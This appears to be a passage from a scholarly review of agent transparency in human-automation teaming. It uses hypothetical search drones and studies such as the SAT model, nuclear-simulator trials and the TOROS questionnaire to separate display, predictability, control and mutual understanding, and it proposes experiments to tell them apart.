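| Climbs by a fixed rule but displays nothing | No | Yes, if she knows when the rule applies | Only what they settled beforehand |
| Searches according to what it thinks she wants, without telling her | Incomplete | Often not | Only on the drone's side |
| Is well understood but can't be redirected | Yes | Yes | Yes, if understanding doesn't require the power to act on it |

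Suppose the erratic drone has a faulty threat detector. Its display correctly shows its height and the threat it has supposedly detected, but the drone may be back at its normal height by the time a second drone arrives to help. *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020) summarizes the challenges that Klein and colleagues set out, and reports that these researchers require predictability because teammates need to plan around a partner's actions.

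The erratic drone's display is still useful if it records the height from which the drone searched each part of the valley. If the drone searched half the valley from each height, the average detection rate was 0.75. The operator can raise that rate by repeating the search only in the half that the drone covered from the greater height. The display's forecasts are less helpful and may do harm. Chen cites work by Bhaskara and colleagues indicating that such forecasts can lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much.

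The drone with the fixed rule climbs whenever it detects a threat, stays up for ten minutes and comes back down. If the operator receives the same threat reports as the drone, she can work out its height and detection rate without a message from it. But if only the drone can detect the threat, she may not know that it has climbed, even if she knows the rule perfectly.

Predictability therefore depends on both how consistently the machine behaves and what the person knows about the situation. The pilot at Bangalore had a similar problem, since he probably didn't know how close he was to triggering the mode change.

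The third drone in the table models its operator without telling her. She often points her camera at the river road, so the drone infers that she expects the vehicle to be there. After it climbs, it spends most of its remaining time searching the road. If the inference is right, this may be the best use of its weakened sensors. If she was watching the road for a rescue team, the drone neglects the hillside for no good reason. Even if the display shows its route, she can't correct the mistaken inference because she doesn't know about it.

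Lyons would require the drone to convey what it believes about her. Without that, this is a one-sided understanding, however accurate it is.

The drone that can't be redirected is harder to classify. Suppose it accepts messages and has accurate information about what the operator wants, but another headquarters controls the airspace and has locked its flight plan. The operator knows why it has climbed, when it will descend and that it now misses the vehicle 40% of the time. This information still helps her, because she won't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that the valley is clear.

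It would be odd to call this drone opaque, since it hides nothing from her. The case supports treating control as something a good partner needs in addition to transparency. Someone who defines mutual understanding as the ability to notice and correct a mismatch could disagree, but would have to say whether "correct" applies to the drone's beliefs or its flight path.

### The National Academies table

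The National Academies committee made the most detailed attempt to combine the accounts, in a table of the information operators need. The members reviewed the literature, chose the key points from seven sources and sorted them by level of situation awareness. The sources include Endsley's work, Lyons, the SAT papers, Lee and See, and Sarter and Woods.

In the table, system status falls under perception, understandability under comprehension, and predictability under projection. Other entries cover the system's history and what team members need to know about one another, including who has which task and how the person is coping.

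This is a useful checklist for the climbing drone because it would remind a designer to show the new height, the data on the threat, the reason for the climb, the uncertainty of the results and the planned descent. The sources also complement one another. The committee credits Endsley and Wickens with including the raw data a system uses, and Lyons with including environmental constraints on its performance.

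Combining the sources hides some of their disagreements, though. The committee's definition joins Endsley's 2003 definition to part of the SAT definition, but it attributes to the AI system abilities that the SAT researchers attributed to the interface. Readers won't notice this change unless they check the original SAT definition.

Predictability also changes when it is treated as an item in a list of information, where it consists mainly of planned actions, expected outcomes and uncertainty. The erratic drone could provide all three and revise them every few seconds, so a designer could count the item as covered. The drone with the fixed rule would provide none of this information, even if its operator could predict its behavior well.

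The table covers only information, so it leaves out control. A drone could provide everything in the table and still be impossible to redirect. None of the seven sources is an account of joint activity or Coactive Design.

In its chapter on situation awareness, the prepublication copy of the National Academies report treats common ground as another name for shared situation awareness. The committee notes that some researchers have found common ground hard to apply and measure, while well-developed measures of shared awareness already exist. This is a sensible practical reason to prefer one term, but the two ideas aren't the same. Even if the brigade commander and his subordinate had both been aware of the change on their shared map, the commander wouldn't have known that his subordinate was aware of it.

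The table doesn't rank the information either, and the committee left open whether operators should receive it continuously, in sequence or on demand. Until someone settles these questions, designers can use the table as a list of information to consider, but they can't use it to decide what to omit.

### The Defense Science Board's list

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), a report for the US Department of Defense, keeps apart several things that other accounts combine. It lists six barriers to trust in autonomous systems:

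- The machine senses and reasons differently from people.
- It lacks awareness of itself or its surroundings.
- Its observability, predictability, directability and auditability are low.
- People and machines don't adequately understand their common goals.
- The interface is ineffective.
- The system learns, so its abilities and limits change.

The board explains the four qualities in the third barrier separately. It cites Johnson and colleagues for the first three and adds a fourth, auditability, which requires a permanent, understandable record of the reasoning behind the machine's decisions and actions.

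This separation helps an investigator find out what went wrong with the search, and each possible problem needs a different fix. The operator may not have known that the drone had climbed, may have had no warning that it was about to, or may have known but been unable to send help. There may also be no record afterwards of why it climbed.

The board also distinguishes all of these from a failure to understand common goals. Its example comes from airliner accidents of the 1990s, in which the crew might be trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the flight management computer was carrying out a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The board thinks that training can help with such conflicts but that future machines may also need to be better at recognizing the operator's goals.

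Treating the interface as a separate barrier is also useful. The board says that pointing and clicking can slow communication when people are short of time. A drone might show its height and detection rate only in a menu that takes the operator too long to reach. Redesigning the menu would help in that case, but not if the drone had never measured its detection rate.

For systems that learn, the board suggests giving human teammates a history of the machine's training and experience, so they can judge it much as soldiers judge a colleague by rank and service record. It also suggests that people and machines could rehearse missions together. Both suggestions fit Miller's proposal to give operators information before the task, but the board presents them as possible approaches and did not test them.

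In 2016, the board expected some of these barriers to be overcome sooner than others. It thought observability and directability were likely to be available in the near term, while mutual predictability, shared mental models and an understanding of intent might come only in the long term. This was a panel's forecast, not a measurement, but it shows that the board considered mutual understanding harder to engineer than displays and controls.

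The list isn't based on a single idea of transparency. The board uses the word only in passing, for instance when it says that transparent decision-making can help to explain decisions. A designer with a limited budget can't use the list to decide whether to pay for better warnings or a second drone. Some of the categories also overlap. For example, the board expects designers to achieve predictability partly through advance indications, which are themselves information for the operator to observe.

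The board classes a system that follows prescriptive rules without any deviation as automated, not autonomous. The drone with the fixed climbing rule, one of the separating cases, is therefore a borderline case of autonomy at best. An autonomous drone could choose between climbing, hiding behind a ridge and leaving the valley, so its operator would find it harder to predict without a display.

Later uses of the list have been less careful about these distinctions. *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), a US Army Research Laboratory statement, quotes the board's barriers and says Chen and her colleagues developed the SAT model to address them. But they published the model in 2014, two years before the board's report, and its three levels don't cover directability or auditability. The statement is more convincing on two-way transparency, which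 Chen calls conceptually straightforward but challenging to implement in real time.

### The 2018 mini review

Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, reviewed research on robots that combine autonomous behaviour with some human control. They call transparency a kind of "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings packed into it. Its meaning is still unsettled enough that Verhagen (2026) devotes a section of a doctoral dissertation to defining agent transparency and explainability.

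One of the meanings the review distinguishes is mechanical transparency. A robotic exoskeleton is transparent in this sense if it follows the wearer's movements without noticeable resistance. This is close to the computing sense. It has little to do with the climbing drone, and a designer who confused it with the human factors sense might try to make the climb as hard to notice as possible.

Alonso and de la Puente describe one of the most common meanings of transparency as the observability and predictability of the system's behaviour. They say this covers Wiener's three questions. The definition is short, so it is easier to use than the board's six barriers or the committee's long table. Under this definition, information can also come from the machine's movements. The review discusses "legible" motion, which reveals a robot's intentions to an observer. Someone in the valley could learn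 something even about the drone with no display by watching it climb.

A drone can be predictable without being observable, and vice versa. The review quotes Miller's 2014 statement that transparency is "essentially the opposite of unpredictability", and his 2018 definition, which concerns how readily people can know the automation's mechanisms and rationale. The drone with the fixed rule might satisfy the 2014 definition, and the erratic drone the 2018 one. Requiring both qualities excludes both drones, but doesn't tell a designer which quality to favor when improving one makes the other worse.

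Alonso and de la Puente also say that researchers usually consider transparency a property of the interface because interface design and training are the main ways to improve it. That reason doesn't support the conclusion, because training can help an operator predict when a drone will climb without changing the interface. They treat Lyons and Havig's definition similarly, moving from shared awareness between human and machine to the interface as the main way to achieve it. This makes the review easier to organise but neglects the relationship between human and machine.

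They set robot-of-human transparency aside because their review focuses on what people learn about the robot. Their brief description of it emphasises the robot's awareness of people and mentions only two studies in which the robot tells the operator what intention it has recognised. The description could therefore include a case that Lyons's definition excludes, in which the drone infers its operator's interest in the river road without telling the operator.

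Their definition does not include directability, although they say that a robot should convey how to correct errors. For the climbing drone, this could mean telling the operator that a second drone would reduce the miss rate to 0.16, but she would still need a second drone and the authority to send it.

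## What experiments and questionnaires can tell apart

The four drones that separate the readings are hypothetical. To find out which quality helps real operators, researchers have to change one quality and hold the others constant. Most experiments have changed what the machine displays, but researchers could also change how regularly it behaves, whether the operator can redirect it, or what information it has about her.

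### What researchers vary

Bhaskara defines transparency as the operator's awareness of what an agent does, decides and intends. But the five studies in her review, published in 2015 and 2016, changed the amount of information on a screen rather than setting that awareness directly. They usually added new information to what a simpler display already showed.

| Study and task | Simplest display | First addition | Second addition | Third addition |
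| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado: plans for unmanned vehicles | The plan | Reasons | Uncertainty | None |
| Stowers: plans for unmanned vehicles | The plan and reasons | Predicted success | Uncertainty | None |
| Wright: routes for a convoy | The recommended change | The reason | The age of the report | None |
| Wright: routes for soldiers on foot | Routes coloured by time and energy | Reasons | Effect on the mission's total resources | None |
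| Selkowitz: the Autonomous Squad Member | The robot's current state | Reasons | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |

"High transparency" means different things in different studies, which may be one reason their results conflict. Mercado and colleagues found that people trusted the agent's decisions more when they saw its reasons and uncertainty than when they saw only its plan, but showing uncertainty did not similarly raise trust in the Squad Member.

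In Mercado's study, giving reasons helped people both accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, while adding information about uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting wrong ones. When people saw only the plan, they accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations and rejected about 55% of the wrong ones. When they also saw the reasons, they accepted 87% and rejected 67%. With uncertainty information added, they rejected 81% of the wrong recommendations and accepted 89% of the correct ones, but the increase in acceptance was not significant.

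More information sometimes made performance worse. In one of the experiments with soldiers on foot, a robot joined the team and participants had to save its fuel. Those who saw both the reasons and how each route would affect the mission's total resources used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons.

All five studies therefore tested transparency only as information on a display, not as the agent's regularity or the operator's power to redirect it. Researchers usually assume that this information improves the operator's mental model, which then leads to better calibrated trust and better performance. Bhaskara points out that only one of the five studies measured situation awareness and none tested whether people's mental models had improved. The studies show that some displays led to better choices, but not that they did so by helping people understand the agent.

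Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that in research on the SAT model, interface designers had expressed the three levels differently from one interface to another. Some interfaces also showed information at a different level from the one the model assigns it to. They judged it premature to call the model validated.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

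Human factors researchers have also tested transparency as a property of the display with professionals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in full-scope nuclear power plant simulators, which reproduce the control of a whole plant. The experiments tested the principle that an interface should make the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly observable.

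The first two experiments applied this principle to automation that works on individual parts of the plant, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. In the third, the automation took over a larger job, carrying out the steps of operating procedures, and dedicated displays represented it as an agent.

The first two experiments appeared to confirm that transparency improves human performance, but the third did not replicate the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents.

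This result matters for the display reading because most of the recent interest in transparency concerns agents. It has several possible explanations. An interlock follows a fixed rule, so a crew that can see its state may be able to work out the rest. Automation that executes a procedure goes through many steps, and knowing its current state may be less help in predicting what comes next. It also takes over work that the crew would otherwise do, so the crew may be less engaged. Or the dedicated displays may have been less useful than those in the earlier experiments.

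The three experiments can't separate these explanations, because the type of automation and the type of display changed together. A failure to replicate also doesn't prove that there was no benefit. To test the predictability explanation, researchers would have to give crews the same display for two versions of the procedure automation, one more regular than the other. To test mutual understanding, they would need automation that tracks the crew's goals.

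Skraaning and colleagues also warn that visible automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks, and cite a 2009 experiment in which this happened at HAMMLAB, a research simulator in Norway. They contrast the 737 MAX with electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of traction during braking or steering and saves thousands of lives a year. They see little reason to show drivers how it works.

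Stability control fits a definition of transparency as predictability better than one of transparency as display. It helps the car go where the driver steers, so drivers can usually predict what the car will do without knowing that the software has acted. Its safety record shows that the system works, but doesn't show that drivers understand it, and they may never need to.

### Adding "we" to a robot's messages

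Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020) come closer to testing the idea of partnership. Participants supervised a remote ground robot that followed a path and reported to them by text message. The researchers varied how much information the messages contained and their "team orientation", which depended on whether the robot used "We" statements that presented it and the participant as one team. For instance, the robot might write "We have reached the checkpoint" instead of "Checkpoint reached."

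More information had both benefits and limitations. According to Skraaning and colleagues, it had no effect on situation awareness and made a large difference to only some of the measured dimensions of workload. The "We" statements were ineffective and possibly harmful.

A robot can write "we" without any information about its partner, so this isn't evidence against mutual understanding. The statement "We have reached the checkpoint" conveys membership of a team but not the robot's estimate of what the operator is doing, so it isn't robot-of-human transparency as Lyons defines it. It is closer to the assurances of goodwill that Lyons and Havig suggested.

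The experiment therefore tests how much information a robot gives and how it gives it. A fairer test of mutual understanding would compare messages that reveal different amounts about the robot's model of the operator. For example, one robot could write, "I am searching the west side," and another could write, "I am searching the west side because you are covering the east." If the operator has just moved to the west side, only the second message shows her that the robot is wrong about where she is.

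### A questionnaire about transparency

Experiments like these start from the researchers' own idea of transparency. Another approach is to ask people about a robot and see how their answers group together. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to develop a questionnaire, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS).

The researchers began with four expected dimensions. Legibility is whether people can tell what a robot is doing, explainability is whether they can tell why, and predictability is whether they can tell what it will do next. "Meta-understanding" is whether all this helps them build a mental model of how the robot works. The researchers wrote 16 statements for each dimension and asked people to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Some statements described the robot ("The robot's behavior is predictable") and others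 described the respondent's experience ("I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves").

In the first experiment, 322 people saw pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station, in eight versions that covered each combination of low or high explainability, legibility and predictability. The researchers then used exploratory factor analysis to group questionnaire statements whose answers tended to rise and fall together. They removed statements that fitted no group clearly or largely repeated others, which left 26 in three groups instead of the expected four.

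- Illegibility has ten statements, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." It combines most of what remained of legibility and meta-understanding.
- Explainability has seven, such as "The robot provides detailed explanations of its actions."
- Predictability has nine, such as "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions."

The second experiment tested these groups of statements on 901 new people, who watched videos of a robot called Pepper and answered in English, German or Italian. The three-factor model fitted the answers better than models with one, two or four factors, though less well in German than in the other languages. The statements grouped the same way in all three languages, but speakers of different languages seemed to use the rating scale differently, so researchers should be careful about comparing average scores between languages.

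Eight of the ten statements in the Illegibility factor are worded negatively, and people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones, whatever the subject. A reviewer asked whether the factor was just a collection of negative statements. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a model that divided the statements into positive and negative ones, and it fitted poorly. They think people notice a robot's behaviour more when it doesn't make sense.

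### What the three factors resemble

Predictability matches the second reading of transparency, at least as an observer experiences it. Explainability is closest to the display reading because it concerns the information a robot provides, although the robot could provide it by speaking. Illegibility doesn't match any single reading. It concerns whether people understand the robot's purpose and inner workings, and a good display, regular behaviour or a good partnership might each improve that understanding.

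No factor resembles mutual understanding, but the questionnaire couldn't have produced one. Factor analysis only groups answers to the questions researchers ask, and none of the four original dimensions concerned what the robot knew about the person or whether the person could redirect it. The participants were also watching a robot rather than working with it, so they had no partnership to judge.

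The first experiment also shows that the factors are hard to separate in practice. The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in scores that a change accounts for.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on Illegibility | Effect on Explainability | Effect on Predictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
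| Legibility | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Predictability | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Changing the robot's explainability affected people's ratings of its predictability more than changing its predictability did (0.12 against 0.07). The change in explainability may just have been more noticeable in the pictures, or people may feel they can predict a robot once they have heard a reason for its behaviour. Either way, we can't tell from a high predictability score whether the robot behaves regularly or explains itself well. The three scores were also strongly correlated (0.73 to 0.75).

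### Feeling that you understand

Angelopoulos and colleagues say that their scale measures perceived transparency, which can differ from actual understanding. Participants in their experiments did not have to predict what the robot would do and then find out whether they were right. Someone who confidently expects the wrong behavior could still agree with every positive statement about predictability.

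There is a serious risk that TOROS scores don't reflect how well people understand a robot. The people in Fong's experiment who misunderstood the robot but never questioned it might well have given it good scores. An operator who has learned a robot's weaknesses might score it lower because she knows how much she can't predict.

The questionnaire is still useful because people who feel confused by a robot may refuse to use it, even if they could predict its behavior quite well. Researchers could also give people both the questionnaire and a prediction test. Someone who scores high on the questionnaire but low on the test has been misled, either by the robot or by herself, and a designer should want to know about such people before the robot goes into service.

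An assessor could also check what a system discloses without asking users anything. Skraaning and colleagues describe one such project at the engineering organisation IEEE, whose P7001 working group set out to define "measurable, testable levels of transparency". It planned separate levels for five groups, including users and accident investigators, because each group needs different information. Common levels would make systems easier to compare than the displays in Bhaskara's five studies are. But a system could meet a demanding level of disclosure and still confuse its users.

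### Why better performance doesn't settle the question

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles and decided whether to agree with an automated adviser. More transparency improved their accuracy, decision time, perceived workload and trust. These results are encouraging for display designers, but they don't show that transparency itself is information on a display.

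We would expect the same result under all three readings. On the display reading, performance improved because the system became more transparent. If transparency means predictability, the display may have helped people anticipate what the system would do or when its advice would fail. If it means mutual understanding, the display may have revealed mismatches between the system's assumptions and the operator's. If a result is equally likely under all three readings, it gives us no reason to prefer one of them.

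As with the Squad Member, an experiment that changes only the display does not show whether training, a simpler machine or a better partnership would have worked as well.

If crews do no better with a display, that doesn't settle the question either, because supporters of the display reading can say that the display was badly designed or showed the wrong things. They could say this about the third nuclear experiment.

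### An experiment that would separate the readings

A better experiment would vary the display and the operator's control separately. Suppose participants supervise a simulated search drone. Half of them see only its position, and the other half also see its goal, reasons and next planned action. In each half, some participants can redirect the drone and others can't.

The simulation stops at random moments and the screen goes blank. The participant chooses which of four actions the drone will take next, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also count how many missing vehicles the team finds. Here is one set of results they might get.

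| Display | Can't redirect the drone | Can redirect the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position only | 50% of predictions correct, 60% of vehicles found | 55% of predictions correct, 65% of vehicles found |
| Full display | 80% of predictions correct, 60% of vehicles found | 80% of predictions correct, 80% of vehicles found |

In this case, the full display helps people predict what the drone will do whether or not they can redirect it, but it improves the search only for those who can. That would support treating control as separate from transparency, and as something an operator needs to benefit from transparency. If participants with control predicted the drone's behavior well even with the simple display, control would be a source of understanding. They might have learned how the drone works by giving it orders and watching what it did.

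The prediction test should ask only about actions the drone chooses for itself, because someone who has just ordered it to descend can easily predict that it will. People with the full display may also be repeating what they read there, as may have happened in the Squad Member experiment. To check whether people have learned something lasting about the drone, the study should therefore end with a test in which everyone has the simple display, no one has control, and the drone faces situations no one has seen before.

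This design still doesn't separate the effect of the display from that of the machine's own predictability. To do that, the researchers would need two versions of the drone, one that follows a regular rule and one that behaves erratically, which makes eight groups. If people with the regular drone did as well in the final test with the simple display as with the full one, the full display would be unnecessary for that kind of understanding. If the full display let people predict the erratic drone's next action too, but they still couldn't plan around it, that would show why predicting the next action isn't enough.

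Testing mutual understanding requires another change to the experiment. Partway through some missions, the researchers could privately give the participant a new priority, such as finding a rescue team before the missing vehicle. One version of the drone would display its estimate of her priority, and another would act on the same estimate without displaying it. The main measure would be how long the estimate differs from her actual priority. The researchers should record both when she first reports the mismatch and when the drone changes course, to separate noticing the mismatch from correcting it.

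Such an experiment would need many participants, because its most interesting results are interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. With N people divided equally among the four original groups and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error for the overall effect of the display is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the difference between two such effects, each measured in half of the people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Because halving a standard error requires four times as many people, if 100 participants are enough to detect an overall effect, the researchers need 400 to detect an interaction of the same size equally well.

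### Studies that come close

Some studies have already varied something besides the amount of information. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* reports an experiment with a virtual search-and-rescue robot that measured trust, workload and situation awareness. It varied how the robot communicated and how much the partners depended on each other, which is different from varying whether people could redirect the robot. High interdependence reduced team performance but strengthened the association between situation awareness and performance. Joint-activity theory would predict this stronger association, since knowing what a partner is doing matters more when your own work depends on it.

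In Lakhmani (2019), some robots asked for information, which is one part of two-way communication. The experiment couldn't separate the value of the information the robot had from the burden of answering its questions.

*The Journey or the Destination* (2024) comes closer to separating information from predictability. After 82 people had learned how a robot was supposed to carry out a mission, the robot departed from the plan. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation but stayed stable when it gave one, and the explanation didn't increase reported workload. But the robot departed from the plan in every condition, and the main measure was trust, so we can't tell whether people who received an explanation would have predicted the next departure any better.

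Newer studies still concentrate on information. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. In 2025, Gegoff and colleagues asked whether the benefits of transparency depend on the system also recommending a decision. The same year, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose a display, but not change how the system reasoned.

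A small change to the Tatasciore experiment would bring it much closer to the one needed here. When the adviser doesn't account for rain, some participants would be able to add it to the calculation and have the system score the vehicles again, while others could only accept or reject the advice. Both groups would then predict which vehicle the system would recommend on missions they hadn't seen before.
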